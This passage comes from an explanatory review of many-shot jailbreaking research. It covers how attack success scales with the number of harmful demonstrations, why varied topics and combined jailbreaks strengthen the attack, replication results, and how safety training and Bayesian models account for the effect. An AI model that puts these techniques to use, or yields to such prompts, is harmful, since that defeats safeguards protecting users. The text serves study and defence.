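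*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports a different result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Replacing the standard labels with invented ones weakened the attack, and on three datasets of harmful answers it also flattened the slope. On the fourth dataset, which the researchers built from Anil and colleagues' insults, the slope was −0.013 with either kind of label. Anil and colleagues tested only insults, so the two studies' slope results agree on the one kind of data they share. Formatting may have little effect on how fast a model learns to be rude but more on how fast it learns to give dangerous answers.

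Adding a second jailbreak can also make harmful answers more likely, even with few demonstrations. Anil and colleagues combined the demonstrations with a jailbreak that sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. On requests about regulated goods, the combination was more effective than the demonstrations alone at every prompt length they tested.

Adding an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens found by a search that uses the model's weights, gave mixed results. The suffix made harmful answers far more likely when there were no demonstrations, but it had much less effect in longer prompts. The researchers suspected that its effect depended on its exact position in the text. When they searched for a suffix that worked after ten demonstrations, its effect no longer varied strongly with prompt length. An attacker therefore can't assume that combining two jailbreaks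 will make an attack stronger, but a combination that fails may work after it is adjusted.

### Demonstrations on other topics

An attacker who wants dangerous information usually doesn't already have it, so they can't write demonstrations that contain it. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether demonstrations on one topic could make Claude 2.0 answer requests on another.

For requests about deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, but demonstrations from all the categories except deception worked about as well as demonstrations about deception. In similar tests on the other categories, leaving out the target topic usually weakened the attack, but its success still rose with the number of demonstrations.

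One explanation is that a prompt full of discriminatory answers is consistent both with an assistant that discriminates and with one that complies with any request. When the examples cover several kinds of harm, the second description fits much better. The two-part mixture cannot represent this difference because it treats all harmful behavior as a single part. A model with separate parts for different kinds of harm, and another for general compliance, would account for it more naturally.

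Anil and colleagues suggest that a long and diverse enough prompt might work as a universal jailbreak, succeeding whatever the final request is. Their experiment supports only a weaker claim, because it covered four broad categories that probably overlap. For instance, answering questions about spreading hatred already gives some help with manipulating people.

More recent work also finds that attacks succeed more often when the demonstrations are varied. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) attacked models that accept both images and text. They kept the number of demonstrations fixed and varied how many categories of harm the demonstrations covered. In the text version of the attack, going from one category to eight raised the success rate from 26% to 42% on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 28% to 44% on Google's Gemini-3.5.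 Their explanation is that a second example of the same kind of harm adds less new evidence than an example of a different kind.

### Replications and newer models

A separate group within Anil and colleagues' team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark for jailbreaks. The group tested 200 harmful requests and took its demonstrations from other models' answers in HarmBench's published data. With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests to Claude 2.0. The best earlier attack in the comparison, in which a second language model writes the attack prompts, had succeeded on 2%. Combining the demonstrations with other jailbreaks raised the rate to around 40%.

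GPT-4 judged the answers in the replication, while the 2% rate came from HarmBench's own classifier. On a sample of 200,000 answers, the two judges agreed 91% of the time, and when they disagreed, HarmBench's classifier was usually the one that labeled the answer harmful. The change of judge therefore probably didn't exaggerate the many-shot attack's advantage.

In the replication, demonstrations from the same category as the final request made the attack more effective, especially when there were few of them. This is compatible with the benefit of diversity, because varied examples are the best substitute when the attacker lacks closely related ones.

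The team calls this an unofficial replication because it shared an employer and a target model with the original work. Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024) provide an outside check in *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*. They took 418 harmful requests from two English datasets, generated answers with a model that had no safety training, translated the pairs into Italian and tested six small open models from four families. Harmful answers became more likely in every model as demonstrations were added, as measured by negative log-likelihood, with clear diminishing returns. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 68% with one demonstration to 84% with 32.

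The models gave unsafe answers to most of the Italian requests after a single demonstration, which makes these results less useful for judging safety training. Gemma 2B appeared to become safer at 32 demonstrations, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had started to produce nonsense, which the judge counted as safe.

The five models in Anil and colleagues' main comparison all date from 2023, so the attack success rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do today. But adding demonstrations can still help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that going from no demonstrations to twelve raised the success rate of their text attack from 11% to 47% on GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Gemini-3.5.

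Those figures aren't directly comparable with the ones for Claude 2.0. Zhang and colleagues also altered the text or images in their prompts to strengthen the attack, which may be why it sometimes succeeded with no demonstrations. They stopped at twelve demonstrations and reported only success rates, so we can't tell from their results whether newer models have a different slope or just a different starting point.

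## What standard and targeted safety training did to the curve

Researchers need attack curves from the same model at several stages of its training to tell a change in slope from a change in starting point. Outsiders rarely have access to those stages, but Anil and colleagues could measure Anthropic's own models during training. They found that both ordinary safety training and training aimed at this particular attack moved the curve up and left it about as steep as before. Harmful answers started out less likely, but adding demonstrations still made them more likely at about the same rate.

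### Ordinary safety training

Measuring a whole curve takes little computation. Each token's probability depends only on the text before it, so a single pass over a prompt with 32 questions and answers yields 32 scores. The tenth answer's score, for example, shows how likely that answer is after nine demonstrations. Anil and colleagues averaged these scores over many shuffled prompts and repeated the measurement during training.

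The supervised fine-tuning series covers the insults test at five points, from 10% of the way through training to the end. The two reinforcement learning series cover insults at five points between 20% and 80% of training, and requests about deception at three points between 30% and the end. In all three series, the curve's starting point rose and its exponent did not fall.

Training made harmful behavior less probable without demonstrations, which raised the intercept on the plot of negative log-likelihood. The paper's main text says that the intercept increased, but a figure caption says that it decreased, even though the same caption also says that harmful behavior became less probable.

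When the curve is shallow, even a small rise in C can mean that an attacker needs many more demonstrations. If the curve has no floor, multiplying C by r multiplies the number needed by r^(1/α). During supervised training, the scores for insults lay roughly between 100 and 120. A curve that falls from 120 to 101 over the first 32 demonstrations has an exponent of about 0.05. If training then raises C by only 10%, the attacker needs 1.1^20, or 6.7, times as many demonstrations, so an attack that used to work with 128 would need about 860.

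### Could the rise be an artifact?

Negative log-likelihood on harmful answers can rise without the model becoming safer. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the continuations it is most likely to produce, which lowers the probability of almost any text it wouldn't have written itself. A harmful answer written by another model would then have a higher negative log-likelihood even if the trained model were just as likely to produce harmful answers of its own.

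Anil and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the sampling temperature. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, and software divides these scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. If overconfidence caused the rise, a higher temperature should bring the curve most of the way back down.

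Six temperatures between 0.7 and 1.9 were tried on Claude 2.0, using the insults test. The best, 1.3, lowered the curve's starting point only slightly compared with how much it had risen during reinforcement learning, so overconfidence explains little of that rise.

The check can't rule out a change in style. Such a change would also make the fixed harmful answers less likely, and no single temperature would undo it. Anil and colleagues suggest a similar mismatch in style to explain why some harmless answers became less likely in a later experiment. It could also explain part of the curve's rise for harmful answers.

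### Training against the attack itself

A model might fail to resist many-shot attacks simply because ordinary safety training may contain few prompts like them. Anil and colleagues therefore added such attacks to the training data.

In the supervised version, each training prompt contained one to ten demonstrations. The demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which made eight combinations. The final answer was always harmless. In the hardest case, the prompt contained up to ten harmful answers to harmful questions, followed by another harmful question, and the model still learned to give a harmless answer. The researchers included harmless demonstrations so that the model would keep handling long prompts normally.

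They tested the model with up to 30 demonstrations, three times the longest attack in training, at five points from before this training began to after more than a billion tokens of it. The starting point for harmful answers rose steadily, but the slope hardly changed, both for harmful requests and for harmless questions.

For the reinforcement learning version, Anil and colleagues started with a smaller Claude 2.0 model (called Claude Instant in the preprint) that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten demonstrations and kept the general conversations that train a model to be helpful. The attacks could still work on this model, so it would sometimes give harmful answers, which a preference model (a second model that scores answers) would penalize. Over 200 training steps, the starting point rose and the slope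 again stayed the same. Increasing the attacks' share of the prompts, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

The models were trained only on short attacks, which may well matter at 200 demonstrations but doesn't explain the whole result. The tests also covered prompts with ten or fewer demonstrations, and the researchers describe the slope as largely unaffected over the full range. If the models had learned to resist short attacks but failed to generalize to longer ones, the curve should have been flat up to about ten demonstrations and then fallen.

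### Harmless examples as a control

Anil and colleagues also tested how the same training affected learning from good examples. They showed the model harmless answers and measured how likely it was to give a harmless final answer. Before training, more examples made a harmless answer more likely, as in other in-context learning. After enough training, the slope fell to about zero, so adding examples made almost no difference.

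One slope vanished, so fine-tuning can change a slope and the measurement can detect the change. The unchanged slope for harmful answers is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of a method that always gives the same exponent.

The researchers attribute this to the model having learned the distribution of harmless answers. Before training, harmless examples in the prompt gave the model information about what kind of answer should come next. Afterward, its weights already contained that information, so ten more examples added nothing. Harmful examples still added information because they differed from the answers the model had learned to give. On this reading, training changed the model's default behavior without weakening its ability to learn a different behavior from the prompt.

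This would be a disappointing result for a defender, because the training data could have taught the model a more general rule. The correct final answer was harmless whatever the demonstrations contained, so a model that had learned to ignore the assistant's behavior in earlier turns would have done well on all eight combinations, and both slopes would have gone to zero. The model seems instead to have learned to give harmless answers by default.

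This may be because supervised training rewards a model for giving the harmless answer a high probability, and little reward is left to gain once that probability is close to its maximum. If the chance of a harmful answer is one in a billion without demonstrations and one in a million with ten, the negative log-likelihood of harmful behavior falls from 20.7 to 13.8, a clear slope. But the negative log-likelihood of answering harmlessly rises by only about a millionth, so training has almost no effect on the remaining slope.

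Reinforcement learning has a similar problem, because it can penalize only the harmful answers that the model produces. If prompts with ten demonstrations almost never produce a harmful answer, training has almost nothing to penalize, even if 200 demonstrations would still work. Anil and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it's right, training should include attacks long enough to succeed, and developers would have to lengthen them as the model improves.

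The reinforcement learning results fit the researchers' explanation less well. The slope for harmless answers went to about zero here too, but the harmless answers in the test became less likely during training. Anil and colleagues think the model's style had moved away from the style of the test answers, since the training mix also contained general examples of helpfulness. But in that case, demonstrations in the old style should have been informative again, and the model should have learned from them. Perhaps reinforcement learning made the model less likely to adapt its style to harmless examples, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

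### Does an unchanged slope mean only a delay?

An unchanged slope means only a delay as long as training doesn't also raise the floor, K. Anil and colleagues report that K didn't shift significantly during either kind of training. However, K is hard to estimate from short prompts. Consider two invented curves on roughly the same scale as the insult scores, one without a floor and one with a floor of 60:

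| Demonstrations | 120·n^(−0.05) | 60·n^(−0.11) + 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120.0 | 120.0 |
| 8 | 108.2 | 107.7 |
| 32 | 100.9 | 101.0 |
| 1,024 | 84.9 | 88.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 60.1 | 73.1 |

The two curves differ by at most half a point up to 32 demonstrations, so they would be hard to tell apart in an experiment that stopped there. With more demonstrations, the first curve eventually falls below any positive target, while the second stays above 60. The targeted supervised experiment stopped at 30 demonstrations. Its data are good evidence that the model was still learning from harmful examples in that range, but much weaker evidence about what would happen with thousands.

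A rise in K can also look like a rise in C. Suppose that training adds 20 points to the first curve at every length, which changes only the floor. A straight line fitted to the first 32 demonstrations on logarithmic axes would then start at 140 instead of 120, and its slope would fall from 0.05 to about 0.042. On a plot, the old and new lines would look almost parallel.

Small changes in the slope matter too. In the earlier example, where the starting point was four times the target, lowering α from 0.2 to 0.17 would raise the number of demonstrations needed from 1,024 to about 3,500. The paper gives no error bars, so readers can't tell whether it could have detected a change of that size. Anil and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that several datasets showing the same trend are more valuable than one precise measurement. That is reasonable for the claim that harmful answers become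 more likely with more demonstrations, but a claim that something did not change depends more on precision.

In the training experiments, Anil and colleagues also scored fixed answers and gave no corresponding success rates. In their summary for general readers, they say that harmful outputs "eventually appeared" after fine-tuning against the attack, but not how many demonstrations this took. That number would be more useful than the exponent to a developer deciding how long a context window to offer.

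### Other models

These training experiments all used Anthropic models from around 2023, and other researchers can't repeat them exactly because the models, data and code are proprietary. Evidence from other models is mostly consistent with the results. Using their Bayesian formula, Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning made unsafe behavior initially less likely in Llama 3.1 8B but did not prevent many-shot attacks.

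The pattern also appears outside language models. *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) describes a transformer that predicts points on a polynomial. It was fine-tuned to cap its predictions at a threshold, as a stand-in for safety training, and then given examples that exceeded the cap. The more such examples the prompt contained, the more often the model exceeded the cap too. Since the task does not involve harm, this suggests the weakness may be a general feature of fine-tuning and in-context learning. But the experiment did not test whether fine-tuning had changed the slope.

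Dai and Patel found evidence that training can change how a model learns from its prompt. They compared OLMo-3.1-32B after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse answers), and after further reinforcement learning. Each prompt combined a fixed number of harmful demonstrations with a varying number of harmless ones. After supervised fine-tuning, adding harmless demonstrations made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request. This effect was no longer detectable after preference optimization, and it didn't return after reinforcement learning.

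Preference optimization therefore seems to have changed how strongly the model responded to one kind of demonstration, in addition to any change in its starting point. The comparison concerns harmless demonstrations, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the slope for harmful ones stays the same. It shows that training methods can differ in how they affect in-context learning, and that results from one developer's methods may not apply to another's.

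### What a higher starting point is worth

Anil and colleagues think that existing training works well against short attacks but fails against long ones. They also warn that a second jailbreak can lower the starting point again. In the example with an exponent of 0.05, lowering the starting point by about 9% would cancel a 10% rise and bring the number of demonstrations the attack needs from 860 back to 128.

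Their evidence for this comes from Claude 2.0 as released. They didn't report testing combined jailbreaks on the models they had trained on many-shot attacks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain from that training an attacker could undo. A second jailbreak may also work less well on a model that has had more safety training. Still, a defense that depends on the starting point has to hold against every jailbreak that can shift that point, including undiscovered ones.

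For this reason, they argue that an effective solution should reduce the slope or raise the floor. They leave open whether fine-tuning can do this. Their experiments mostly added more data and training to existing methods, and they say that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning might work better, although it would probably be hard to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. Later work tried to reduce the slope. *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs* tests whether marking who wrote each part of a prompt flattens the curve, and *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports that fine-tuning on many-shot attacks with appropriate refusals substantially flattened it.

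## Does training change what a model knows or only what it expects

Safety training can make a harmful answer less likely by weakening a model's ability to produce it, or by leaving that ability intact and lowering the model's expectation that the text calls for harmful behavior. Demonstrations can reverse the second change because they are evidence about what the text calls for. In the experiments on Anthropic's models, training raised the attack curve's starting point and hardly changed its slope. This pattern is indirect evidence of the second kind of change.

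Arora and colleagues derived a formula for in-context learning that has separate terms for what a model knows and what it expects. They fitted it to models before and after training to see which terms changed.

### The Bayesian law

The formula describes an ideal learner that has to work out which of several tasks a prompt comes from. A task can be any regular behavior, such as translating into French or complying with harmful requests. Two sets of numbers describe the learner:

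- The prior ρₘ (rho) is the probability of task m before any demonstrations. The priors of all the tasks add up to 1.
- The likelihood Pₘ is the probability that task m gives to a demonstration.

The priors stand for what the model expects, and the likelihoods for what it knows about each task. The derivation has four steps:

1. By Bayes' rule, the weight on a task after n demonstrations is proportional to its prior times the probability that it gives to all the demonstrations together. Statisticians call this weight the posterior.
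2. If the demonstrations are independent, their joint probability is a product of n likelihoods. Arora and colleagues also treat the demonstrations as identical, as a stand-in for average behavior, so the product is Pₘ^n.
3. The learner predicts the next example by averaging the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by their posteriors. This puts one more factor of Pₘ into each term of the numerator.
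4. Real demonstrations contain many tokens and differ in how informative they are, so the researchers multiply n by an efficiency coefficient, E. (They call it K, but it has nothing to do with the floor K of the power law.)

The result, with Σ standing for a sum over all tasks, is

probability of the next example = Σ ρₘ·Pₘ^(En+1) / Σ ρₘ·Pₘ^(En)

With E = 1, each demonstration counts as one full Bayesian update, while with E = 0.1, ten demonstrations together count as one.

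The full law has too many adjustable numbers to be practical. With five tasks, it has 31: five priors, the efficiency, and 25 likelihoods for the probability that each task gives to examples from each of the five. Arora and colleagues cut the total to 16 by assuming that a task gives the same probability to examples from any of the other tasks. In their tests on small models, the full version fit complete curves slightly better than the reduced one, but its error was almost four times as large when predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5%, which is a typical sign of overfitting.

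### A worked example

With only two behaviors, the law uses the same updating rule as the mixture theorem of Wei and colleagues. Let h be the probability that the harmful behavior gives to a demonstrated answer, and s the probability that the ordinary behavior gives to it. After n demonstrations,

odds of the harmful behavior = prior odds × (h/s)^(En)

Suppose h = 0.9, s = 0.6 and E = 1. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the prior odds are 1 in 1,000, the two behaviors become equally likely when 1.5^n = 1,000, so n = ln 1,000 / ln 1.5, or about 17. The probability of a harmful answer starts at 0.60 because the ordinary behavior already gives harmful answers that often in this example. It rises to 0.62 after 10 demonstrations, 0.75 after 17 and 0.89 after 25, and never exceeds 0.9.

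Training could change any of the three numbers:

| What training changes | Factor per demonstration | Demonstrations until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (h = 0.9, s = 0.6, prior odds 1 in 1,000) | 1.5 | 17 |
| Prior odds fall to 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 34 |
| h falls from 0.9 to 0.65 | 1.08 | 86 |
| h falls to 0.6 or lower | 1 or less | Never |
| s falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 3 | 6 |

Cutting the prior odds by a factor of 1,000 only doubles the number of demonstrations the attacker needs. Lowering h to 0.65 multiplies that number by five and also lowers the maximum probability of a harmful answer. When h is no greater than s, the demonstrations are no longer evidence for the harmful behavior, so a longer prompt doesn't help the attacker.

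The last row of the table is less intuitive. If the ordinary behavior becomes less likely to produce harmful answers, the model is safer without demonstrations, but each harmful demonstration is harder to explain as ordinary behavior and so shifts the odds further toward the harmful behavior. Wolf and colleagues had conjectured something similar about reinforcement learning.

The terms correspond roughly to parts of an attack curve. The prior affects where the curve starts, the ratio h/s and the efficiency affect how fast it falls, and h sets its floor at −ln h. Lowering the prior alone therefore delays the attack, whereas at least part of the effect of lowering h is to raise the floor.

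### Why reinforcement learning might change only the prior

There is a theoretical reason to expect some training to work through the prior. Developers often combine reinforcement learning with a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets out the known solution to this problem. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives each answer the probability

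new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula has the same structure as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and the reward in the role of evidence. No answer that was possible before becomes impossible unless its reward is minus infinity.

If a refusal earns d more reward than a harmful answer in every prompt, with or without demonstrations, the odds of a harmful answer fall by a factor of e^(d/β) at every prompt length. If d is 6.9 times β, the odds fall a thousandfold, and if each demonstration multiplies them by 1.5, the attacker needs about 17 more demonstrations to offset the drop. The model still learns from the demonstrations at the same rate.

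To do better, the training would need to include prompts with many demonstrations and a reward gap that widens as their number grows. The argument also describes an ideal solution, which Fan notes that developers' algorithms only approximate, so real training could change more than the prior, or change the prior unevenly.

### Five artificial tasks

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers, using tasks the researchers knew exactly. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters on text from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. Each process generates a different kind of sequence, and every transformer was trained on all five. The researchers then prompted each transformer with short sequences from one process and measured the probability it gave to the correct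 last symbol of the next sequence.

Transformers with at least three layers learned from such prompts. Each process had supplied about a fifth of the training text, so the fitted priors should have been roughly equal, and they were. Longer demonstrations, which contain more information, led to higher fitted efficiency. These checks suggest that the fitted values do measure priors and efficiency, at least in this simple setting.

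The researchers then fine-tuned the transformers on only the first process to simulate safety training. The other four processes represented unwanted behavior, and a prompt full of their sequences represented an attack. The amount of fine-tuning data ranged from 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes through the pre-training data.

Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left the likelihoods mostly intact. Past a certain amount, almost all the prior weight moved abruptly to the favored process, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach this point. With heavier fine-tuning, the likelihoods for the unwanted processes also fell, so demonstrations could no longer fully restore the old behavior.

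The effect of model size on the likelihoods is less clear. According to the paper's discussion, the likelihoods changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning in all the models, but according to a figure caption, suppression was slower in larger models. In an earlier version of the experiment, every model trained for the same number of steps, and fine-tuning changed the small models' likelihoods much faster. Arora and colleagues attribute most of that difference to insufficient pre-training of the small models, and it largely disappeared when they gave every model the same amount of computation instead.

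They also tried direct preference optimization on pairs of sequences, one from the favored process and one from another. This changed the models' knowledge more than supervised fine-tuning did, but it also lowered the likelihoods for the favored process. The method rewards a gap between the likelihoods of the two sequences, and that gap can widen even while both become less probable. A developer who used it to remove a harmful ability could damage useful ones too.

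The toy experiments are the best evidence in the paper that enough training can limit in-context learning as well as delay it. However, the law fitted worse as training became heavier. Its average error was about 3% of the mean observed probability after pre-training, 7% across the supervised fine-tuning experiments and 9% across those with preference optimization. The competing formulas got worse by similar amounts. The split between priors and knowledge is therefore least reliable for the most heavily trained models, the ones whose knowledge seemed to change.

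### Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning

Arora and colleagues then fitted the law to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, three from Google's Gemma family and four from Meta's Llama family. The six datasets covered logic problems, common-sense questions, three harmful personality traits and harmful requests from HarmBench. Prompts were at most about 4,000 tokens long for Gemma and 8,000 for Llama. The researchers discarded the last tenth of each curve because many models degraded there.

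For the harmful requests, they generated answers with a model without safety training and gave every answer the same opening phrase. They then measured the probability of that phrase instead of judging whole answers. This method is precise and takes little compute, but it misses harmful answers that begin in other ways.

The law fitted the personality questions much better than the harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the typical error was about 2% of the mean observed probability for the personality traits and 19% for the harmful requests in HarmBench. On Gemma 2B, the HarmBench error was 121%, larger than the mean probability itself, and the other formulas did about as badly there. For most of the seven models, the fits provide little information about how demonstrations affect responses to harmful requests.

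Arora and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B with its base version. Instruction tuning includes safety training and the other training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the fits, the tuned model had a lower prior for the harmful requests and for all three harmful traits. But as demonstrations accumulated, the posterior for each behavior rose until it leveled off near its maximum, as it did in the base model. They conclude that instruction tuning changed only the priors, not the model's knowledge of the tasks. They suggest that this may be because developers use much less computation for instruction tuning than for pre-training.

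The rise of the posterior is weaker evidence than it seems. Whenever h is greater than s, the law implies that the posterior approaches 1 if the prompt is long enough. The researchers also constrained their fits so that a behavior always gave more probability to its own examples than to others, to make the numbers easier to interpret. This constraint makes it harder for a fit to show that demonstrations have stopped being informative. The leveling off of the posterior within the few thousand tokens they tested is more informative than its rise.

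A high posterior also doesn't mean that harmful answers are common, because their probability can't exceed the likelihood under the harmful behavior. The appendix lists this likelihood and the efficiency for both versions of the model, and both changed:

| Dataset | Likelihood, base | Likelihood, tuned | Efficiency, base | Efficiency, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
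| Machiavellianism | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.155 | 0.064 |

(The ranges cover both the harmful trait and its opposite, which the researchers fitted together.)

For harmful requests, the likelihood fell by more than half. Taken literally, this means that the opening phrase would never become more than 39% likely in the tuned model, however many demonstrations the prompt contained, and the floor of the attack curve would rise from about 0.17 to 0.94. Such a limit on the harmful behavior contradicts the conclusion that only the priors changed.

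A more cautious reading is that the tuned model had a different style and tended to open its harmful answers with other words. The researchers recorded only the probability of one phrase, which isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations. The base model is also awkward to compare with, since its performance got worse as prompts got longer.

On the personality questions, by contrast, the base model never assigned a high probability to the demonstrated answer, while the tuned model came to assign it a probability close to 1. Instruction tuning seems to have made the model better at following a pattern of yes-or-no answers, including harmful ones.

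The efficiency rose for harmful requests and fell for the three traits. This doesn't show how the speed of learning changed, because the speed also depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods. Some of the efficiency estimates may also be unreliable. For the logic problems, the estimate rose 46-fold after tuning, from 0.033 to 1.54, and it is hard to believe that the model learned that much more from each example.

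### Why demonstrations must count for less and less

Under the Bayesian law, every demonstration is equally strong evidence. A low efficiency weakens them all by the same factor, so the curve takes longer to rise but keeps its shape. In the worked example, the posterior reaches 10% after about 12 demonstrations and 90% after about 22. If the efficiency were 0.1, it would reach those levels after about 116 and 225 demonstrations, and the second number would still be roughly twice the first.

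The curves that researchers have measured usually rise more gradually. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* therefore lets the total evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations, N. The measured negative log-likelihoods follow a power law, in which the nth demonstration adds an amount proportional to n^(−α). Adding up these amounts from the first demonstration to the Nth gives a total of roughly

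total evidence = γ·N^(1−α)

where γ (gamma) is a constant and α is the exponent of the power law. With α = 0, every demonstration counts equally. With α = 0.5, the total grows with the square root of N, so four times as many demonstrations provide only twice as much evidence.

The difference is easiest to see in two learners that start from prior odds of 1 in 1,000 and reach even odds after 17 demonstrations:

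| Weight on the harmful behavior | Demonstrations if evidence grows with N | Demonstrations if evidence grows with √N |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 8 |
| 50% | 17 | 17 |
| 90% | 22 | 30 |
| 99% | 28 | 47 |
| 99.9% | 34 | 68 |

The second learner starts to change earlier but takes much longer to finish. A developer who tested it with only a few demonstrations would get more warning, and an attacker would need a much longer prompt to get harmful answers nearly every time.

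The slower growth doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. The researchers added it because they needed it to fit the measured curves, following *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). Wurgaft and colleagues developed their theory to explain why small transformers switch during training between memorizing their training tasks and learning a general method. They assumed that the loss falls as a power law in the amount of training data. That assumption is plausible for demonstrations in a prompt too, but the theory doesn't explain why a later demonstration should be weaker evidence than an earlier one.

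Overlap between similar demonstrations and averaging over many requests may both contribute, and the model may also compress a long prompt imperfectly.

### Shifting the prior from inside the model

The same researchers tested whether directly changing a model's internal activity acts like a change in the prior. Their method, activation steering, uses two contrasting sets of text, such as answers that match a psychopathic persona and answers that don't. They average the model's internal activity on each set and subtract the second average from the first, which gives a direction in the model's internal space. While the model runs, they add a multiple of this direction, m, to its activity at one layer. A positive m pushes the model toward the persona, and a negative m pushes it away.

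If the model represents the persona along a straight line, steering should add a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains. The combined formula is

log odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the log of the prior odds and a measures how strongly the model responds to steering. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

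N* = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The researchers tested this mainly on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 demonstrations of five personas and 33 steering strengths. They fitted the formula with some of the strengths left out, then used it to predict the model's answers at those strengths. The correlation was 0.98 for the model's answers and 0.97 for the switch point N*. On two other models of similar size, it was 0.91 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

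These are impressive results for a formula with four fitted numbers. But the tests only covered steering strengths within a range that the researchers had already explored. They don't show that a few short prompts would be enough to predict the switch point for a new behavior or a much longer prompt.

The formula also helps explain why behavior can change so sharply. Near N*, a small change in steering or in the number of demonstrations can move the model from mostly ordinary answers to mostly persona-matching ones. Llama 3.1 70B switched after only a few demonstrations, many fewer than the smaller models often needed, and the formula predicted its answers equally well. The formula also worked, with a correlation of 0.96, when the researchers taught a model to swap the labels in a sentiment test, which has nothing to do with personality.

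Steering isn't the same as safety training, but it shows what a change in only the prior would look like. The learning curve moves sideways on an axis of accumulated evidence, while the speed of learning stays the same. Because later demonstrations add less evidence than earlier ones, the shift delays the switch in behavior by more than simple Bayesian updating would suggest.

A researcher can't tell from N* alone whether training has lowered the prior or slowed the learning. Without steering, N* depends on b and γ only through their ratio, so doubling the size of b has the same effect as halving γ. To tell the two apart, the researcher also needs to measure b from how the model answers with no demonstrations. Measuring b is easy for yes-or-no questions but hard for detailed harmful answers, which may be extremely improbable without demonstrations.

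The straight-line relationship no longer holds when steering is too strong, and answers drift toward an even split between yes and no, even after many demonstrations. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The predicted curve is fitted to averages over many prompts, so a single prompt can depart from it.

### Are language models really Bayesian?

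A formula can fit a learning curve without describing how the model learns, and rival formulas did about as well as the Bayesian law. On the seven instruction-tuned models, the average errors ranged from 16.0% for an S-shaped logistic curve to 16.8% for the power law, with the Bayesian law at 16.3%. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. The researchers say the models' behavior is compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but accept that their results don't prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

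The Bayesian law best predicted the small models' learning curves from the first 5% of each curve. With the first 10%, the power law was more accurate for the three largest of the five transformers, and with half of each curve, the formulas were nearly tied. So the Bayesian law's main success is predicting from very few demonstrations, and the evidence for that comes from artificial data.

The similar errors matter less for predicting an attack than for explaining it. If the logistic curve fits equally well, researchers can describe the same data without mentioning priors or knowledge at all. The separation between the two then comes from the choice of formula. A prior is also hard to measure on its own when a curve stops early. While the harmful behavior still has little weight, the rise in the probability of a harmful answer is approximately

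prior × (h − s) × growth from the demonstrations

Since the efficiency is free to vary, halving the prior and halving the gap between h and s produce the same early curve. In longer prompts, the curve reaches its old ceiling if the prior was halved, but levels off below it if the gap was halved. Showing that training changed only the prior therefore requires prompts long enough to reveal where the curve levels off.

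In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the Bayesian hypothesis without fitting learning curves. They checked for a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose a learner has seen 50 coin flips and then generates more itself. The generated flips contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions.

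Most of the models Falck and colleagues tested behaved roughly as expected with 25 invented flips, but the predictions drifted more often with 100. In a test with continuous numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. The uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly than it should have as the number of examples grew. The team concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, but the attack curves also show slower learning than Bayes' rule predicts.

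Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models break the exact rules of Bayesian learning and measure how much worse their predictions are as a result. After 256 examples of a random choice between two outcomes, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were only 0.020 bits per symbol worse than an ideal Bayesian learner's, and those of the 14-billion-parameter version were 0.011 bits worse. The predictions were also closer to the ideal learner's than to those of a simple rule that counts frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

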